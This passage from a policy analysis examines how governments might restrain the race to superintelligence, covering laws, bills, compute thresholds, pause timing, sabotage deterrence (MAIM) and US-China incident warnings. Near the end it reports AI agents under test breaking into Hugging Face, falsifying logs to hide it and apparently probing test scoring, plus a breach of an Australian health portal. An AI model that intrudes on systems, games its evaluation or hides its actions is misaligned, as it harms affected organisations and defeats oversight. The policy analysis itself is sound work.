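Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. At first nothing gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted. By early December, however, it had told frontier developers to hire external auditors by the end of the year, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports. The accord sets no penalty for missing that deadline, but companies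 might comply to avoid angering an administration that has already taken models off the market.

By June 2026, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they go to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order also selects models by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another way might escape review.

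In the same month the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively withdrew them from sale. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. Fortune (2026) adds that the administration has kept its framework for reviewing models private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can’t have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It is doubtful that the rules are voluntary, since a president can evidently stop a release with powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. But export controls only restrict transfers of a model and do not in themselves prevent its developer from training a stronger one.

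### Laws already on the books

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials permanent powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine the model itself and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

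These powers depend on a company wanting to sell in Europe. The Act largely exempts research done before a model reaches the market, and it exempts military and national security uses altogether. The Commission could keep a dangerous American model away from European customers but could not stop its developer from building it.

California relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or inform the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, one of the few requirements that apply to a system before its release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives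 developers 72 hours to report incidents. Both states let companies decide how much danger is acceptable.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the country's internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The regulator is mainly concerned with political content. The rules do not cover companies that do not serve the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a far more capable model for its own use without breaking them.

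None of these laws bans building superintelligence, and neither does US federal law. A developer that filed its reports, passed its audits and kept the system in-house could build it lawfully under all of them.

### Bills that would let officials stop a project

Three bills in Congress, compared by Hashim and colleagues, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with formal authority to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released, much as the administration already does informally. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations.

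The SAFE AI Act, a draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. This would solve much of the problem of what officials can see, because the evaluators could find out what is in training and how much of the research AI is doing by itself, instead of seeing only a finished product just before release. They would still need the skill to interpret what they found, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

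SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow, or limit the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs look easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips, while laboratories can disagree for months about how capable a model is.

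The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to foresee the harm, because victims bring the evidence to court. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but victims couldn't get compensation after a loss of control that left no functioning courts.

The power to order a halt to work is the strongest in these bills and the hardest to use at the right moment. In the version of the FRONTIER Act described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Clear evidence of such a risk may appear only after training, when the weights can be copied in minutes. The president can also fire the secretary,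 and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. This would help if a system malfunctioned, but much less if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

Speed is a problem for the legislators too. The emergency powers in SAFE would start almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would begin in July 2028.

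### Where to draw a compute line

Licences need a threshold, and legislators usually choose training compute because officials can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill that never became law, would have made the Energy Department test every system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that refused would have been fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A leading developer might choose to pay that minimum, $365 million a year, rather than comply.

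A company running 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in about five months. With 100,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 15 days. That much hardware and electricity use would be hard to hide from the host country's government, but an official who relied on annual reports could miss the whole training run.

More efficient training makes any fixed compute threshold less effective. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which at the same 40% utilization is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. A government can lower its threshold as methods improve, but each reduction covers more companies that are nowhere near superintelligence.

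### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. As Roussel and colleagues report, it set two conditions for lifting the ban: most scientists would have to agree that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to support the project strongly. The statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed.

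Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their ban would be permanent, rather than lasting until scientists reached a consensus. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations during the pause.

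The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

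The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court would have to decide which tasks count and how many are enough. In the usual terminology, the bill would ban AGI. It might even cover a product already on sale, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day the company released GPT-6 Astra that the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Press accounts describe the bill as covering only systems that exceed human ability, which would be a much narrower ban.

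If AGI can quickly design its own successors, a law that applies only to superintelligence may take effect too late to be enforced. Other proposals therefore restrict the process of self-improvement. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that designs more capable AI) until safeguards are in place. Such a law might prevent an intelligence explosion without outlawing capable assistants, but inspectors would have to decide when an engineer's use of coding agents counts as self-improvement.

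Americans want AI developers restrained much more than Congress does. In a September poll reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the figure at 67%, with 2% saying AI is advancing too slowly, and adds that four in five want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These results don't show how many people would still want a slowdown if China were about to take the lead.

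Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means winning over 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. A security or incident-reporting law might attract that many, but a permanent ban on superintelligence probably won't while Trump is president.

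### How much time one country can buy

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six to eight months. If the United States halted development and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, they would catch up in about that time. The time needed would change in inverse proportion to their pace, so doubling the pace would halve it.

| Chinese pace after an American halt | Months until China draws level |
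|---|---|
| Twice the present pace | 3 to 4 |
| Present pace | 6 to 8 |
| Two-thirds of it | 9 to 12 |
| Half of it | 12 to 16 |
| A quarter of it | 24 to 32 |

Dario Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two" to make AI safe. If China keeps its present pace, the American lead would cover only about six to eight months of that. For the lead to cover a full year, Chinese progress would have to slow to between half and two-thirds of its present speed, and for two years, to between a quarter and a third.

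Slowing development would delay the frontier no longer than halting it would. If American developers worked at half speed, China would need 12 to 16 months to catch up, instead of the six to eight it would need if they stopped. But the Americans would do six to eight months' worth of work in that time, so the frontier would arrive only six to eight months later than planned. Slowing down does have a practical advantage over a halt, because researchers would keep getting somewhat stronger systems to study.

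All of these figures are for halts that use up the whole lead. A government that wanted to resume work with a three-month lead could halt it for only three to five months. The lead may also be smaller than it appears from public models if Chinese developers hold back their best work, or larger if American developers do.

A law still allows a much longer pause than a company could manage alone. If Anthropic stopped by itself, its American rivals would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. A law that binds all of them lets them stop for as long as the country's lead over China lasts, without losing ground to each other.

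A country that leads in AI can use up its lead on a pause in development, but only once, so the timing is difficult to choose. Halting today would give researchers some months to study systems that they do not yet understand well. Halting once AI can do most of the safety research might produce much more research in the same time. But a government that waits for that point may miss it, particularly if only AI company employees can see it coming.

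### Whether restraint hands over the race

Critics usually object that China would use those months to win. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The calculation above supports part of this objection, because a two-year halt would leave the United States well over a year behind if China kept its present pace.

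One reply is that a pause would slow Chinese developers by leaving them no new American models to copy. But the slowdown would come too late to support the case for a pause. A developer seven months behind can keep learning from the models Americans have already released until it has nearly caught up. After that, it would have to make progress without them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese developers catch up after seven months and then advance at half speed because they no longer have a leader to copy. A one-year American halt would put them ahead by two and a half months of progress at today's pace, instead of the five months they would gain at full speed. A two-year halt would put them ahead by eight and a half months instead of 17. The end of copying would therefore not preserve the lead, but it would limit how far a pausing leader falls behind and slow the whole world's approach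 to superintelligence.

Washington would have to combine a pause with other measures, such as tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights, to slow China before it caught up. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, the real lead over China could be close to zero whatever the benchmarks show, and a pause would achieve almost nothing. A law requiring companies to secure their weights before training stronger models would slow them for a while, but it would also protect the lead that any later pause depends on. That may make it the easiest form of restraint to defend to people who want the United States to win.

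A second reply is that rules in a large market can make foreign developers test more thoroughly and report more failures, without their governments' consent. The EU's rules cover any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, and companies often prefer to offer one product worldwide rather than a separate version for each market. Legal scholars call this influence the Brussels effect.

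The effect weakens as a rule becomes more burdensome. A developer will write extra reports to keep its European customers, but one required to give up superintelligence could leave the market or sell Europe an older model. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions has little reason to give it up for one region's subscriptions, and a secret state project has no customers to lose. Conditions on market access can therefore make developers who sell their models more careful, but they can't determine who builds superintelligence or how many try.

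Sharing safety methods does not depend on customers. If American researchers used a pause to find a quick way to detect deception in a model, they could publish it, and a Chinese developer in a hurry would have a reason to use it because a system that escaped would endanger that developer too. The method would have to be quick because a developer that is racing will skip anything slow. Sharing could also help the rival go faster, since techniques that make a model more reliable at following instructions also make it a better product.

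*Against racing to AGI* argues that a state can influence whether its rival races. If so, a law should do this better than a speech, since foreign governments can read the law and see that companies are losing money by obeying it. But the law does not oblige those governments to respond in kind, and a country that is behind may see the leader's pause as its best chance to overtake. Congress could limit that danger by ending a pause automatically once a foreign developer came within, say, three months of the American frontier. Someone would have to measure that gap, and existing estimates differ too much to determine when the clause should take effect.

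## Threatening or sabotaging a rival's project

A state that is losing the race to superintelligence can try to sabotage the leader's project. It could tamper with the software, cut the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. It can do this without its own frontier developer or the leader's consent. But it can't control how the leader responds, and the leader may have nuclear weapons.

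In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. At least one security analyst has urged Washington to consider strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI. Strategists call such strikes preventive attacks because they are meant to stop a threat before it materialises.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

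Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospect of such attacks could keep states from racing at all. In March 2025 they described a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Their argument has four steps:

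1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether the rival keeps control of it or not.
2. States will see it coming, because they spy on one another's AI projects.
3. States can disable a project they fear, by anything from covert interference with a training run to physical damage.
4. A government that expects this will not dare to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable. The regime does not depend on goodwill. In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, the post that introduced the paper, Hendrycks argues that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end a race between governments for military dominance.

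The threat grows in stages, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage, moves on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and strikes data centres only if these fail. The rival has a chance to stop its project at each stage.

Several policies are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would declare in advance what they will not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals see enough of their projects, perhaps through agreed inspections, to prevent attacks on harmless ones.

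Some of these policies make a government more willing to consider an attack, which makes its threats more believable. For example, it would hesitate less to bomb a data centre in a desert than one beside a city. A state that wants to discourage attacks therefore has an incentive to build near cities. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions placing likely targets near civilians as a way to make escalation seem more likely if anyone strikes them.

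Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the debate in December 2025. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) restates MAIM as three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, it will therefore attack American AI projects, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These claims support the prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone. They are also part of the case for recommending that the two countries advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, though a reader can accept the prediction without endorsing that recommendation.

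The roles could be reversed. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason to attack than China does, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

### How threatening a rival's success would look

A state has little reason to attack a rival's project unless it expects the rival's success to ruin it. For China, Delaney defines ruin as the overthrow of the Communist Party or the end of the country's status as a great power. He estimates a 70% chance that Chinese leaders would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to cause one of these outcomes.

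In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks leaders would have less to fear. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years, since people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the use of AI matters as much as the quality of the best model. An intelligence explosion would undermine this reassurance, and Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could make leaders reconsider.

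A country with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Delaney distinguishes between being sure to win a conflict and being able to win it with almost no losses. The United States might prefer growth and trade to a confrontation in which a few Chinese warheads could still reach its cities. But China could hardly rely on such restraint, because American promises would be difficult to enforce once nobody could pressure the United States.

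Delaney considers one way to make such a promise more binding. American developers could instruct their models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block the creation of any successor without the same rule. The US government may be unwilling to restrict itself so strictly. China would also need some way to check that no American laboratory had a copy of a model without the rule.

Chinese leaders could have a more selfish reason to leave American projects alone. Mueller suggests that they might let the Americans work out how to build AGI, steal the research and then put it to better use. An attack would destroy the work they hoped to copy. This strategy depends on China having enough chips to run what it copied, and export controls make that less certain.

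### Seeing a project and drawing a line

Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because its intelligence services are capable and American companies probably can't keep them out. He also thinks an intelligence explosion would last for months or years, long enough for China to notice. An unexpected breakthrough could happen faster. China could also have good information and misread it, since many influential people there doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even if China learned how well a new system performs in tests, it might not be able to predict how the system would affect the balance of power.

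Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND had already made similar criticisms of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They also feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia.

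Greater openness would reduce this danger, but it would also show a rival what to copy and where to strike. In her chapter of a multi-author collection, Sarah Kreps goes further and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows how far others have got. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads developers to neglect safety. Kreps's approach might reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of losing control of AI.

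Even with perfect information, a state would not know when to act. A threat works only if its target knows what would trigger it, expects the threatening state to notice, and believes that state will act if the trigger occurs and not otherwise. Rendall and colleagues cite an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how MAIM would need to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

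The trigger for acting against a rival's project is hard to define because superintelligence is a degree of ability, not an event like a nuclear attack. Companies automate AI research a little at a time, so that would not provide a clear red line either. A government could also add chips and lengthen training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Delaney, drawing on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to their critics, gives two answers to this objection. The first is that vague red lines can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft has to do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would shoot. The second is that a state can reveal its red line as it goes, by starting with small acts of sabotage that leave time to negotiate.

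The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because each side can see the other's aircraft on radar but can't be sure what is happening inside the other's laboratories. The second answer seems correct but incomplete. If China sabotaged one large training run and then complained about that run through diplomats, Washington would have a fair idea of what China objected to.

A precise red line has its own disadvantages. Mueller points out that an opponent can safely go right up to it, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. China has a reputation for issuing final warnings and then doing little, so Washington might think China was bluffing even when it wasn't.

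### Whether sabotage would stop a project

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. Both could be right, because an attacker might be able to damage the few sites that train the strongest model but not the whole industry around them. The developer could then resume work elsewhere.

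The leader could also move data centres underground or split training between many sites. This would be expensive and take a long time, and the rival could use that time to catch up. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow a project even if no attack succeeded.

An attacker might do more damage by making the leader distrust its own system. If China inserted a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claimed that it had, American generals might not dare to use the model in a war. Fearon observes that cyberattacks in general have a similar effect. A government that can't be sure its systems haven't been compromised has less confidence in any complicated military operation, and could be slightly less willing to start one.

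Timing is a problem for the attacker. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could use the system to block the attack. A rival that waited for convincing evidence might therefore wait too long, but acting early enough would mean relying on weak evidence and perhaps attacking a project that was never going to succeed.

Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. An attacker can destroy chips, but the researchers still know how they trained the model and probably have copies of its weights. The Stuxnet cyberattack wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran was operating many more within a few years. Delaney counts a Chinese campaign as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. A six-month delay would cancel most of today's American lead, but it would give safety researchers only six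 more months unless the two governments used the time to agree on a slower pace.

### Retaliation by a nuclear power

An attack large enough to cripple the American AI industry could not be anonymous, because few states could carry it out and American sensors would detect it as it approached. Mueller thinks nuclear and conventional forces on both sides do much to discourage attacks on this scale. Rendall and colleagues cite an April 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, who argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

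Smaller attacks are much harder to deter. Below some level of damage, nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation, though neither side knows where that level is. The victim may also be unable to prove who was responsible. But attacks small enough to deny tend to do less damage, so the only attacks a state is willing to risk may be too weak to stop its rival.

Threatening to sabotage an attacker's own AI projects in return may not be enough to deter sabotage. A country far behind in AI would lose less from such an exchange than the leader would, which Mueller compares to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, such as an attack on the rival's economy or armed forces, and a dispute over a data centre could then become a war.

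MAIM succeeds only if the leader gives in before that happens. Delaney thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining dominance, so a president would have good reason to negotiate. It would help if China also agreed to slow down, because the United States would probably retaliate against a country that sabotaged its projects while racing ahead with its own. A president could also avoid humiliation by attributing the slowdown to safety concerns. But leaders don't always choose what is best for their country, and officials who wanted confrontation could call any compromise surrender.

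### An illustration with invented numbers

The decision to attack can be reduced to a simple rule. A state attacks only if

chance that sabotage succeeds × chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage × loss this would bring > expected cost of war

The expected harm from war is the chance that the attack leads to war multiplied by the harm the war would do. All figures below are invented. In the starting case, a rival's dominance would do the state 100 units of harm, and a war, which could become nuclear, would do it 200.

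| Situation | Sabotage succeeds | Rival would otherwise dominate | Loss from dominance | Value of attacking | Expected cost of war | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 40% | 100 | 20 | 10 (5% chance of war) | Yes |
| Rival disperses its compute | 20% | 40% | 100 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Nuclear deterrent likely to survive | 50% | 15% | 100 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Rival credibly promises restraint | 50% | 40% | 40 | 8 | 10 | No |
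| Retaliation more likely | 50% | 40% | 100 | 20 | 30 (15% chance of war) | No |
| Milder doubts about three factors | 40% | 30% | 80 | 9.6 | 10 | No |

Because the factors multiply, serious doubt about any one of them is enough to prevent the attack, and so are milder doubts about three. Someone who finds each step of the argument for sabotage fairly plausible can therefore still conclude that no attack will happen.

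The method of attack matters too. With the same 40% chance of dominance and loss of 100, a cyberattack with a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of causing a war would have an expected gain of 4 and an expected loss of 2, so a rival would attempt it. A missile strike with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a war would have an expected gain of 28 and an expected loss of 60. On these figures, the rival would harass the leader's project but not destroy it.

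Attacking is a worse bet if each attack only delays the rival. Suppose each attack sets the rival back six months and has a 5% chance of starting a war. A three-year delay would take six successful attacks, and the chance that at least one led to war would be about 26%. The expected loss from war would be about 53, more than the value of certain success, which is 40.

But the rule leaves out the risk that the rival loses control of its system, which gives even a state that does not fear conquest a reason to attack. Suppose the state's nuclear deterrent is likely to survive, but there is a 10% chance that the rival's system escapes and does damage of 150. Sabotage that works half the time is then worth another 7.5, for a total of 15, which is enough for the state to attack. So even if Fearon's argument against a decisive advantage is right, other states could still have reason to attack a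 dangerous project.

All of these quantities are beliefs held by a few leaders. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines the variables that create pressure for preventive action. Burdette and Demelash are much less inclined than Hendrycks and colleagues to expect an attack. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, draws on their findings to warn that policymakers who learn how powerful AI could become may also become more willing to attack a rival's project. Warnings about superintelligence could therefore persuade a government to bomb a rival's project as well as to restrain its own developers.

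Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, at least while its rival is insecure. This is sensible, but Washington has limited influence over how AGI is described. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to call their products world-changing, and foreign governments listen to those companies too.

### Odds and preferences

Delaney puts his three claims at 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. He presents this as the chance that AI development slows by at least six months, but his claim that China attacks already includes that delay. By his own definitions, the chance of the delay is therefore 42% (70% of 60%), and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

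These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result. If each claim had an 80% probability, the result would be 51%, and at 50% each it would be about 13%. Even 51% would be a poor basis for national survival, just as nuclear deterrence would have seemed reckless if people had thought it had an even chance of working.

Delaney says that whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and whether a future shared with China would be better or worse than one dominated by the United States. Someone might accept some risk of war to slow development if they think superintelligence will otherwise almost certainly escape control, but would not if they think the technical problem is nearly solved.

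Making the threat of sabotage work and preserving a lead for a later pause call for contradictory security policies. Those who want the threat to work have reason to keep security around AI projects below the highest level, so that rivals can observe them and interfere without using missiles. Stronger protection for model weights would preserve a lead but make such interference harder. Weaker security would also help thieves, including the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from advanced AI. Deliberately keeping security weak would be difficult in the United States, where several private companies own the data centres.

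### Preparing to withstand a rival's advance

Mazarr thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each closely monitors the other's progress, avoids falling far behind and makes its society harder to damage. Neither would trust the promise much at first, but the other measures would still be useful if it failed, because each country could carry them out alone.

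Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related strategy in an April RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that AI might give a rival.

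Both measures aim to reduce the incentive for a preventive attack. If American data centres could recover quickly from sabotage, China would gain less by attacking them. And if the United States expected to withstand whatever a Chinese AGI could do, it would have less reason to attack China's data centres. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers, which stabilised once each side had forces that could survive a surprise attack.

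Rideout has the advantage that a government can begin it without knowing when AGI will arrive or what its rival intends. Mueller notes elsewhere that backup facilities and better ways of tracing an attacker threaten nobody, unlike most weapons. But they cost money from the start, and private companies may resist spending on spare capacity they hope never to need. A defender also has many points to protect, and an attacker can look for any left exposed.

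How well a country could withstand a rival's superintelligence depends on how powerful the system is, and on whether the country has a nuclear deterrent that would survive it, as Fearon expects. Resilience can protect a reckless project as well as a careful one. A state that had secured its data centres against sabotage could race with less fear of interference, and a rival worried that the state's system might escape control would lose one of its few ways to stop the project.

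## Talks and incident warnings between rival governments

A government that discovers a foreign AI agent in a hospital network may mistake a failed experiment for an attack and retaliate. Rival governments can reduce this risk by agreeing to warn each other about serious incidents, which takes much less trust than agreeing to limit what they build. The United States and China announced a channel for such warnings in September 2026, but they have not said which incidents it covers.

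### How a warning would work

A warning has to get from a laboratory to a foreign capital in four steps:

1. The developer notices that its system has done something serious and tells its own government.
2. Officials compare the incident with a threshold that both governments have agreed on.
3. A designated office notifies its counterpart in the other country.
4. The other government compares the message with what it sees on its own networks and judges whether the incident was an accident.

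An incident warning should include details that the recipient can check and use to remove the AI agent, such as when it got in, which accounts it used and whether copies of it are still running. An assurance that nobody meant any harm is weak evidence on its own, because an attacker would say the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a warning could help. Suppose China finds an American agent in one of its networks and initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. If Washington warns of 80% of accidents and sends false warnings to cover 10% of attacks, China's estimate should fall to about 5% after a warning and rise to 66% without one. If Washington warned of only 20% of accidents, the estimates would be 18% with a warning and 33% without one, so China would learn almost nothing from silence.

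A reliable channel therefore makes silence more alarming. This is a problem because developers don't always know what their own systems have done.

### Break-ins by agents under test

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Voice of America, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

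For nine days after the attack began, the developer did not know it had anything to report. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, investigators there would have found a large, coordinated intrusion from the United States, with falsified logs and no explanation from Washington. METR later concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, which an outsider could hardly have guessed.

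Hugging Face is an American company, though developers worldwide use it, including leading Chinese ones. The Australian case more clearly crossed a border. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government in that position has to find out whether anyone copied patients' records and whether the agent reached other systems, and both become harder with each day of delay. As a close American ally, Australia had good reason to believe an American explanation, but China or Russia would have had much less reason to.

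### What each country needs at home

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably need dedicated technical staff for this, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

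No US federal law requires developers to report such incidents. California's law does, but the reports go to the state rather than the federal government. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A break-in that hurt nobody could therefore go unreported.

Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A recent Chinese safety framework covers models that break out of test environments, deceive evaluators or improve themselves, but it is only guidance. Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That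 rule mainly concerns the network that suffers the incident, so it might not reveal that a Chinese AI agent had broken into a computer abroad.

A company may also report less to its own government if it expects officials to pass the details to a rival. An honest account of how 700 agents coordinated an attack would reveal much about what those agents can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that whether it survives will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

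The experts VOA interviewed would set the threshold in different places. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it could overwhelm the office with trivial cases as companies use more agents.

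Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to be honest about accidents. It will not announce its own attacks, but it could warn a rival about criminals using its companies' models. Sisson adds that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

### The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971

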